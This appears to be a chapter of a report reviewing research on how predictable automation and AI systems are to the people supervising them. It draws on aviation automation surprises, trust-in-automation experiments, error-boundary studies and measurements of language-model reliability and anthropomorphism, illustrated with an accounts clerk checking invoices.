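One of Sarter and Woods's cases is the Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. As they reconstruct it, the plane had come within 200 feet of an altitude the crew had entered earlier. At that distance the system automatically enters a phase called altitude acquisition. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which during this phase also switches the plane into a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In that mode the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan. With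 the engines at idle, the plane could hold the chosen speed only by descending very fast. Ten seconds before impact, the crew found out what had happened, but it was too late to recover from idle.

The cockpit displayed the active mode, but a pilot who expects no change has little reason to look. Sarter and Woods infer what the pilot knew from what the plane did. The automation followed its rules exactly, as the autofocus camera at the 1997 debate did, but it was about as unpredictable as that camera to someone who had lost track of one condition in one rule.

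Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator, which helps because the crash could have been a freak case. Fourteen had flown that type in regular service and six were finishing their training on it. Just before takeoff, the pilots had to explain how they would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power, and below 64 knots it will push the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, though three of them realised their mistake when asked directly. One of the four who got it right thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

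The pilots did much better on routine work, and fewer than six had difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The gaps in their knowledge showed up mainly when they had to do something unusual quickly. A supervisor can therefore use a system for a long time and feel comfortable with it, but still be unable to predict what it will do in the cases that matter most.

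Woods and Sarter's later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), describes *automation surprises*, in which the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews mostly discovered the misunderstanding from the plane's movement rather than the displays. By then the plane had already flown past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

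An AI agent that works through a long task by itself can easily meet all three conditions. If it deletes a folder at step nine, the supervisor may not find out until they notice the folder is missing.

Most of this concerns how automation behaves, but one of Sarter and Woods's examples concerns what its output means. In one airliner, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent through the same display, and a separate indication showed which was active. "Two thousand five hundred feet" a minute and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they looked almost the same on the display. The layout stayed the same for both, which was part of the trouble, because the pilot had to look elsewhere to find out what the number meant. The accounts clerk would have the same problem if "NOT FOUND" changed its meaning from day to day.

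Some pilots entered a new target and waited for the plane to pursue it, without activating a mode that would make it do so. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a human crew member, who would understand that a new altitude is one to fly to. The pilots had come to expect the same understanding from an interface made of knobs and abbreviations. Woods and Sarter quote a joking definition of a software agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that users have to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person". A plain manner evidently doesn't stop people from treating a machine like a colleague if they have no better way to predict it.

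### Errors that an operator can correct

Predictability also matters when the automation is wrong. Suppose a dairy worker has to keep milk between 70 and 85 degrees, using a gauge that always reads 5 degrees too high. Once the worker knows to subtract 5, the fault does no harm. A reading of 73 means that the milk is at 68 and needs more heat, and any reading from 75 to 90 means that it is in range.

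Now suppose the gauge is off by 5 degrees every time, but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A reading of 73 could mean 68 or 78, and the worker can't calculate which. Only readings between 75 and 80 guarantee properly heated milk, so the worker has to keep the reading within a 5-degree range instead of a 15-degree one.

A test that looked only at the size of the errors would rate the two gauges as equally bad. The usual formula is

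$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

For the first gauge this is $5^2 + 0 = 25$. For the second, if it errs high and low equally often, it is $0 + 5^2 = 25$. The worker can bring the first gauge's error down to zero by subtracting the bias, but someone who has to act on a single reading can't reduce the variance.

This advantage depends on knowing about the bias. Until somebody compares the first gauge with a good thermometer, it will pass milk at 68 degrees with no sign of a problem, whereas the second gauge's erratic readings at least arouse suspicion. But one comparison is enough to correct the first gauge's later readings, while comparing the second gauge with a good thermometer doesn't show how far off its next reading will be.

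*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports the best-known experiments on this question, which used a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators could set a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated how much they trusted the controller. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and ran the pump by hand when they didn't.

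*Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, reports a finding from Muir and Moray and from a later study that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. Lee and See's explanation is that people can come to trust a machine with a systematic fault if they can develop a strategy for dealing with it. They also cite evidence that people rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

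In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee (not the Lee of the review) rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with students in Japan. The pump either delivered the requested rate, delivered 10% too much, or varied randomly around the requested rate with a standard deviation of 2%. The display of the pump's rate was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, giving nine combinations. Twelve men took part, each after at least eight training sessions, and Lee analysed the results of the nine who never let the plant crash.

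The results only partly support the original finding. On a scale of 0 to 100, overall trust averaged 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, a difference that was just significant (p = .04). With a constantly wrong display, the average was about 79, between the other two, as the theory predicts. Errors in the pump itself made no significant difference, and the averages were the opposite of what the theory predicts, at about 76 for the pump that was always 10% over and 80 for the random one. This may be because a random error of 2% is small enough to miss. The study also had only nine participants, too few for firm conclusions.

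In Lee's experiment, only the display, which is the part the operator reads, clearly affected trust. This result separates the pump's behaviour from the meaning of the display. When a display is wrong in a different way each time, the same figure no longer stands for the same flow.

FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2021 article by Lee and colleagues, which used the same task, as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. This should not count heavily against the comparison of constant and variable errors, because the main disagreement was about the basis of operators' early trust. Muir and Moray found that it depended most on faith in how the machine would cope in future, while Lee and colleagues found that it depended on whether operators could count on the machine to do its job.

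Trust is only a proxy for good supervision. An operator who distrusts an erratic pump and takes over by hand may be right to do so. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, so a fault that lowers trust might improve their monitoring.

That link may not carry over to chatbots. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly young students who used chatbots often, and found practically no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they double-checked them (r = .01). About two thirds said they double-checked. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people who say they check may not do so when they are busy, whereas Muir and Moray studied operators while they ran a plant. The survey is a reason for caution about applying the older result to chatbots,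 but it doesn't show whether people check predictable chatbots more or less.

### Where predictability fits in trust and joint work

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They give three grounds for trust in automation: what it does and has done (*performance*), how it works (*process*), and why its designers built it (*purpose*). They place predictability under performance, together with reliability and ability, though their table of earlier theories lists one author's "predictability" under process. The two categories overlap a little, because a clerk may expect mistakes on credit notes either after seeing several of them or after learning that the system reads minus signs badly.

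The review's account of when trust is appropriate is more useful to a supervisor. Trust should match the system's overall abilities, which Lee and See call *calibration*. It should also differ between the system's functions and change when conditions do, which they call *specificity*. The clerk who trusts the system with ordinary invoices but checks its credit notes has highly specific trust. Predictable behaviour makes that specificity possible. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the clerk could still get the overall level of trust right but couldn't tell which documents deserved less trust.

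So a predictable system shouldn't necessarily be a more trusted one. For the clerk it may mean *less* trust in some outputs than before. (Steady reliability can also breed complacency.)

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) treat predictability as a condition of working together, because what each party does depends on what the other is going to do. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs each decide where to step assuming the other won't suddenly let go. The predictability has to be mutual, so the machine must also be able to anticipate what the person will do. An AI system that keeps preparing payments to a supplier while the clerk is investigating that supplier for fraud fails this requirement, even if its own behaviour is regular.

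Klein and colleagues add that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. If the system keeps adjusting to its operator's way of working, the operator will be reluctant to adjust to the system, because what they learn may soon be out of date. Shneiderman had the same worry in 1993. Klein and colleagues' paper is conceptual and includes no experiment to test this, but a study four years later tested a similar idea.

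### Predictable or accurate?

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) took up the dispute between Maes and Shneiderman over adaptive software. They gave 23 experienced computer users a modified version of Microsoft Word with an extra toolbar, which held copies of eight buttons the user might need next and changed as the user worked. The task was to find and click a series of 60 buttons, either on the extra toolbar or in their usual places in the menus.

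The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable version, it held the eight buttons the person had used most recently, a rule that most participants worked out. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random. Every participant tried all four combinations of accuracy and predictability.

| | Random, 50% accurate | Recent buttons, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Recent buttons, 70% accurate |
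|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| Found it frustrating (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |

Gajos and colleagues found that greater accuracy made people about 10% faster, got them to use the toolbar more and reduced their frustration. Predictability made people feel more in control and gave them a better idea of when the toolbar would have what they needed, but it didn't make them measurably faster. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and for use of the toolbar, and they were mostly wrong.

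Predictability may have had a practical benefit in a follow-up with an eye tracker. People looked at the toolbar in vain 41% of the time when it was random and 34% when it was predictable. Based on the toolbar's accuracy alone, one would expect 40%. People seem to have learned a little about when the predictable toolbar was worth looking at, but the follow-up was too small to show this reliably.

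These results count against any general claim that predictable software works better, but they count for less in supervision because the errors were easy to notice. If the toolbar lacked the right button, the user saw this at once and went to the menu, and nobody could mistake a wrong button for the right one. Under those conditions, being right more often is nearly all that matters. A clerk can mistake a wrong recommendation for a right one, so knowing where to look for errors matters much more.

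The experiment is also one of the few that come close to testing form. The software's choice of which buttons to promote is part of its conduct, but users experience it as a layout that stays put or keeps shifting. A field that kept changing position in the invoice table would be a fairly similar nuisance. These results suggest it would annoy the clerk more than it slowed the work, though the task took only a few minutes, so participants had no time to develop the habits a clerk would have by the two-hundredth invoice.

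### Predictable or legible?

People who work beside a robot have to act before it has finished moving. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared predictable, legible and purely functional motion in a shared tea-making task. Functional motion only reached the goal without hitting anything. As the robot reached for a cup, the participant had to work out from its motion which order the cup belonged to and start on the ingredients.

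Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Purely functional motion could harm coordination, which made the person and robot less efficient together and lowered people's opinion of working with the robot. This extends the earlier experiments, in which people only watched, because here a better guess about the robot's intention changed what the person did next.

The result shows that predictability alone is not always enough for a supervisor. The motion that best matched expectations did worse because participants didn't yet know the goal, and a clerk opening a recommendation doesn't know it either. The experiment supports putting the intended action early in a report, but it isn't direct evidence about wording, because an arm's path is itself the action rather than a description of it.

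### Knowing where the system fails

The closest laboratory match to the clerk's job is an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies an AI system's *error boundary*, its term for the line between the cases the system gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which they inspected objects from a production line, with recommendations from a simulated AI named Marvin. They couldn't tell from an object whether it was defective, but they could learn from experience which kinds of object Marvin tended to get wrong, based on features such as colour and shape.

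Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Declining it earned nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the recommendation is right, accepting it pays on average only when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.8$$

With these stakes, a worker who accepts everything from an AI that is right 80% of the time earns nothing in the long run. The worker can do better only by learning where the AI makes errors.

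Workers did better when the error boundary was simple enough to describe with one or two features. They also did better when it was consistent, meaning that Marvin reliably failed on objects inside the boundary rather than only sometimes. Supervisors can learn such a pattern and allow for it, as they would with a gauge that is always off by 5 degrees. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to the person supervising them.

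The game made learning easier than it often is at work, because players got immediate feedback on every decision. An accounts clerk may learn of a wrong payment weeks later, or never. There may also be no describable boundary between the cases a language model gets right and those it gets wrong, in which case the clerk will learn less from experience than the workers learned about Marvin.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a second paper by the same group, is about what happens when the system improves. Suppose that 10 of the clerk's 200 documents are credit notes, and that the AI system gets all of these wrong and everything else right, making it 95% accurate. The clerk knows the pattern, checks the credit notes carefully, and approves the rest, so all 200 payments are correct. An update then fixes the errors on credit notes but introduces errors on 6 invoices in foreign currencies, which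 raises accuracy to 97%. The clerk still checks only the credit notes and approves the rest, so 6 wrong payments go out.

Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

In the example, compatibility is 184 out of 190, or about 97%. An update that fixed four of the credit notes and broke nothing would also have been 97% accurate, but its compatibility would have been 100%, and the clerk's old habits would still have worked.

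In a similar game, Bansal and colleagues let workers learn where an AI failed, then replaced it with a more accurate version. Teams improved if the new version made errors only where workers already expected them. If it made errors elsewhere, the teams did worse than before, even though the AI was better. In data on loans, hospital deaths and criminal reoffending, the researchers found that ordinary retraining often introduced new errors of this kind. They could reduce the problem by adding a training penalty for mistakes on cases the old version had handled correctly, often with little loss of accuracy.

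Workers in such a game would presumably learn the new boundary eventually, but they would incur losses until then, and each incompatible update would start that period again. The new model's accuracy won't show the problem, because it goes up.

All of this concerns how the automation behaves. Marvin's recommendations looked the same whether its errors were simple or complicated, and before and after an update. Wording them as "PAY" rather than "I think it's fine to go ahead" would not have changed which errors it made. But an output's form can make a change in behaviour visible. Sarter and Woods suggested giving a display a different overall format in each mode, and showing a running history of the instructions and what the automation did with them, though they thought research had barely begun on which signals work. The clerk might similarly see a line that appears only after an update and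 names the kinds of document the new version handles worse. Someone would first have to test the new version on those documents.

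## Does humanlike output lead people to misjudge what a system will do?

Suppose the accounts clerk has just read a friendly answer that explains a complicated discount correctly. The clerk may well assume that the same system can add up a column of figures, because a colleague who understood the discount certainly could. The main argument that humanlike output misleads supervisors generalises from cases like this one:

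1. People predict what an unfamiliar agent will do by analogy with themselves and other people.
2. Humanlike output encourages them to use that analogy.
3. Language models fail in places where a person wouldn't.
4. So people who rely on the analogy look for errors in the wrong places.

The conclusion is more about where people expect errors than how many they expect. Lee and See would call this specificity. A clerk who overrates the system on every kind of invoice can compensate by checking more of everything, but one who expects mistakes on difficult invoices when they are really on easy ones will spend the extra checking on the wrong documents. The evidence is weakest for the claim that humanlike output strengthens the analogy, which is the only step in the argument that concerns style.

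### Why people see minds in machines

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the best-known theory of anthropomorphism, which explains why people treat a machine or an animal as humanlike on some occasions and not on others. In their theory, people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to fit. Motivation also matters, and people anthropomorphize more when they need to explain and predict something's behaviour or when they want company. The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* explains that the knowledge comes partly from being a person and partly from experience of other people. Almost everyone has plenty of this knowledge, but few people know much about how a language model works.

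According to the theory, humanlike output encourages people to see a machine as humanlike, since "Hi! I've had a look" brings a person to mind more readily than a data table does. Erratic behaviour can have the same effect, whatever the machine's manner. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, describes a series of experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2010. In one survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often attributed more of a mind to them. In three experiments, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds were also more active when people judged the unpredictable machines. In another experiment, participants who were paid to predict what a robot in a video would do saw it as more humanlike than those who watched without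 the incentive.

This complicates the case for plain output. Designers may choose a bare format so that people won't liken the system to a person, but people may do so anyway if it behaves erratically, as Woods and Sarter's joke about software agents suggests. Supervisors may be especially prone to this because they have a strong reason to predict what the system will do. If the theory is right, making the system behave more regularly should weaken the analogy somewhat, even if the greeting stays.

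### Does seeing a mind improve prediction?

Humanlike output can lead people to misjudge what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Waytz quotes, described a method of prediction that treats something as a rational agent. You work out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess program can usefully assume that it "wants" to win and will find a strong move, but would learn very little from studying its circuits.

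In a study by Waytz and his colleagues, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterwards, they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. They were rating their own ability, so the result doesn't show that their predictions improved. Waytz says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or only an illusion of control.

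Seeing a system as "like a person" doesn't lead to a single prediction about what it will do. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, imagine a robot that moves away when someone approaches. An observer who thought it was frightened would presumably expect it to keep its distance, while one who thought it was politely making room would expect it to come back once the person had passed. Similarly, when the invoice system writes "I couldn't find a reason for the extra", the clerk could imagine a conscientious colleague who read every email or a busy one who glanced at two.

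In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked participants to make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a human user's behalf, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own preferences, so a cautious person tended to expect the chatbot to make cautious choices.

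He and colleagues model both tendencies at once:

$$\text{predicted choice} = \rho\, a + (1-\rho)\,\bar{a} + r\,b$$

Here $a$ is the predictor's own choice, $\bar{a}$ is the average human choice, and $b$ is how far the AI's choice departs from that average. A perfect predictor has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. Suppose people on average put £40 out of £100 into a risky investment and the AI puts in £70, so $b$ is 30. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.3, someone who would invest £60 predicts that the AI will invest £59, and someone who would invest £20 predicts £39. Both predictions are too low, but the more cautious person's is off by £31 rather than £11.

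Misjudging the AI also distorts what people delegate to it. In the model, losses grow with the square of the error, so a person with average tastes who foresees half of the AI's bias foresees only a quarter of the loss. Improving the AI can leave such people worse off, because they may then delegate decisions they would still make better themselves.

He and colleagues also had people predict other people's choices. Participants relied on their own preferences about as heavily as they had for GPT-4o, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. Past experience with generative AI made no detectable difference to accuracy. The study is good evidence that people use the analogy and that it can mislead them, though it concerns preferences rather than mistakes. GPT-4o is also an old model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that later ones may behave more as people expect. They think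 people's tendency to project their own tastes is likely to last longer, since it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses.

### Does a humanlike manner strengthen the analogy?

The experiment did not vary the chatbot's style, so people may have made the analogy just because they were thinking about an AI chatbot. According to Phillips and de Visser, humanlike features shape people's first impression of a machine, and people revise that impression as they watch what the machine does. On that view, a greeting would matter most to a new clerk and less by the two-hundredth invoice, though some people are always more inclined than others to see human qualities in machines.

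*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which designers gave robots and chatbots a humanlike appearance or polite behaviour. People generally judged such systems to have more humanlike abilities. The paper's own experiments instead varied what people were told about language models. The 470 participants watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

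The companion video raised these ratings, but the machine and tool videos didn't lower them. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people, and also measured reliance. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The machine video seems to have made people more careful without changing how much of a mind they thought the system had. If so, asking people whether a chatbot has intentions is a poor way to predict how well they will supervise it.

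A humanlike feature doesn't always make a machine seem human. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), a robot signalled its next movement with eyes or with arrows, or gave no signal. Participants rated its appearance about 12 out of 100 for humanlikeness with eyes, 9 with arrows and 9 with neither, and the differences weren't statistically significant. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, adding eyes to a robot, or a "Hi!" to an invoice report, may make it seem less humanlike than designers hope or critics fear.

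People also seem to apply human standards to systems with no social manner. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated an AI system that looks for people in front of trains. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the system missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would have spotted the person easily. One explanation is that raters assumed the AI saw as humans do, but it may also be reasonable to mark a system down for missing something obvious. If the first explanation is right, removing an AI system's chatty tone would remove only some of what encourages people to think of it as a person.

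### Failures in unhuman places

By 2024, researchers had many examples of language models failing where people wouldn't. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the models' capabilities as having a different "shape" from human ones. In one of its examples, GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the correct answer was a low-probability number, meaning one that appears less often in writing. A person counting chairs wouldn't be affected by how common the number is.

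*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this more systematically with 32 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers rated most problems on a common difficulty scale from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to fail. If the models had failed as people do, there should have been a range of easy problems they almost never got wrong.

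The models did worse on problems that humans find harder, which supports the analogy. But they still failed at some very easy problems. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on medium and hard problems, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

The more advanced models also gave fewer non-answers, and much of what replaced them was wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured this as

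$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{non-answers}}$$

Suppose an older invoice system explains 50 discrepancies correctly and 10 wrongly, and writes "NOT FOUND" for 40. Wrong explanations make up 20% of its failures. A newer system explains 70 correctly and 25 wrongly, and writes "NOT FOUND" for 5, so wrong explanations make up 83% of its failures. The newer system is more accurate, but the clerk has to catch 25 plausible false explanations instead of 10.

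In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were right. The checkers often accepted wrong answers, and they were no more likely to reject answers to harder questions, even though they could tell which questions were hard. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams came close to being safe, with few errors by either the model or the checker. Answers to these tasks are also the easiest to verify. Most of the checkers weren't experts, so a trained clerk checking invoices might do considerably better.

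These results come from models that are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are old too, and anecdotes can't show how common a fault is.

### How people generalise from one answer

If people expect a model to fail where a person would, they are also likely to draw the wrong lessons from its successes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such pairs of judgements across 79 kinds of task.

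Most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds, which is reasonable, since knowledge of a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When people did change their minds, they did so consistently enough that BERT, a small language model trained on their judgements, could predict it fairly well. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds.

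Some of the inferences would have been sensible about a person. People who saw a correct answer to a calculation about saving and spending became more confident that the system would get a basic sum right. Llama-2, a model from Meta, answered the economics question correctly but got the sum wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in a football puzzle correctly, then failed an almost identical puzzle. Vafa and colleagues also found, according to He and colleagues, that people are good at using a human's performance on one task to guess their performance on another, but poor at doing this for language models. Of all the findings here, this one comes closest to showing that people judge models by analogy with humans and that the analogy misleads them.

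Seeing the system fail may not be enough to correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

To test how much this matters, Vafa and colleagues scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

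The variable $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's belief that it will be correct, and $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong answers. A weight of 1 suits someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50% sure it will be correct, and a weight of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become too confident in it.

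That conclusion rests on small differences, since all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The calculation also used BERT's predictions of what people would believe, and errors in those predictions might explain the models' order. The scores themselves are more worrying than the order. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily at this threshold, each score is roughly the average doubt people would have had about the questions that model got wrong. People would have given every model, weak or strong, a slightly better than 60% chance of correctly answering questions it failed.

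### What has changed with newer models

Newer models succeed much more often, but their remaining errors may still not be where people expect. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI performance on text-based tasks from real jobs. For the frontier models in its sample, it estimates a success rate of 67.0% on tasks at the 1st percentile of duration, 56.6% at the median and 44.0% at the 99th percentile. Longer tasks are harder for the models, as people would expect from human workers, but success falls only gradually with length, and a supervisor who trusted the AI with any quick task would have been wrong about a third of the time. The figures combine models released over a period, so they probably understate what the latest ones can do. The paper projects success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030.

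The most detailed recent measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks, which involved work such as browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times.

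Rabanser and colleagues measure *outcome consistency* by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ across tasks, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. With five attempts, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Every model was only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

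Their measures of *predictability* compare the confidence an agent states after finishing a task with whether it succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is usually more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent can do one without the other. For example, an agent that gets 90 out of 100 invoices right and states 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't tell from its confidence which ten to check.

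Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which matters more for deciding what to check, mostly improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks far less often. Across all models, the most common violation was a money error, such as an incorrect charge or refund.

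An agent's confidence is more useful before it starts, when the supervisor can still do the job another way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

Repeated runs can also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy scores. In *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026), twelve models each did the same job three times. Several made no mistakes on the runs they completed but failed outright on at least one other. Someone who tested them only once might have ranked them among the best.

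### Giving the same answer twice and failing where people expect

None of these measurements shows whether the clerk can foresee an error. Suppose a system always misreads one supplier's credit notes because of their odd layout, and reports 95% confidence each time. Its results are completely consistent, but its confidence is misleading, and a clerk who hasn't noticed the pattern won't expect the errors. Another system might misread about half of all handwritten invoices, and a different half each time it runs. Its results are very inconsistent, but the clerk can guess from the handwriting which documents to check.

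Consistent errors, like those of the milk gauge, are still easier to learn, but comparing the system to a person may lead supervisors to look for the wrong pattern.

An experiment to test whether style matters here would have to keep a system's answers the same, errors included, and change only their style. One group would see a sample of answers in a chatty style, and another would see the same sample in a plain one. Both would then estimate the system's chance of error on new cases before seeing its answers. None of the studies above does this. The studies by Vafa and colleagues and by He and colleagues measured people's predictions but didn't vary the style, while Chen and colleagues varied how people heard about language models and measured reliance. The experiment with robot eyes varied a humanlike cue but concerned a robot's movements. The link from humanlike wording to misplaced expectations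 is therefore still an inference, though the evidence on either side of that link is fairly good.

The measures that Rabanser and colleagues apply to an agent's confidence would work equally well on a clerk's forecasts. Discrimination would be the most informative, because a style that made people more suspicious of everything could improve their calibration without helping them find the errors. If the analogy argument is right, the chatty group should do worse mainly on cases that are easy for people but hard for the model. Thinking of the system as a colleague might even help where people and models struggle with the same things.

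Plain output could also mislead people by suggesting an analogy with a calculator instead of a person. Zhou and colleagues describe how models went from failing at simple sums to adding 50-digit numbers, which might lead people to use them as calculators. Such a user would be baffled when a model failed at "Add 3913 and 92" but correctly answered "3913 + 92 =". Here the calculator analogy is more misleading than the human one, because people also make slips in arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues include structured responses among the features that can make a language model seem authoritative. A clerk may be less inclined to check the subtraction when "+£160" appears in a neat table than when it appears in a sentence that begins "I think".

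## Does a humanlike manner make people check less?

Suppose the accounts clerk handles one batch of invoices with the chatty assistant and a similar batch with the table, and lets two more wrong payments through with the assistant. The clerk may have checked less, opening fewer purchase orders because the friendly tone was reassuring. Or the clerk may have checked just as many orders but sided with the assistant when an order contradicted it.

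Experiments on humanlike chatbots measure at least four outcomes, and discussions of them often treat one as a stand-in for another:

- how humanlike people think the system is
- how much they say they trust it
- how often their final answer agrees with the system's
- how often they verify, meaning that they consult something else before deciding.

Agreement is overreliance only when the system is wrong, and a person can verify an answer and still accept a mistake.

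### Why the four outcomes come apart

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 American adults put 20 ready-made questions to a pretend language model and rated its answers. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

People who rated the system as more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy. Adding the voice made the system seem more humanlike but had no detectable effect on its overall trustworthiness. The voice raised humanlikeness by less than one point out of 25, which may have been too little to affect trust. Or some people may think well of chatbots in every respect, which would produce the correlation even if humanlikeness doesn't create trust.

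The voice made individual answers seem more accurate, but people were no less likely to say they would check them against other sources. The word "I" had no consistent effect. It made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounds like an expert when the answer is about medicines and like someone giving an opinion when it is about careers. They also suspect that participants ignored the opening phrase because it was the same every time, much as Trouvain's blind students ignored the spoken hyphens.

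*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research's summary, the voice again made the model seem more humanlike and more accurate in every generation, and the word "I" again had no general effect.

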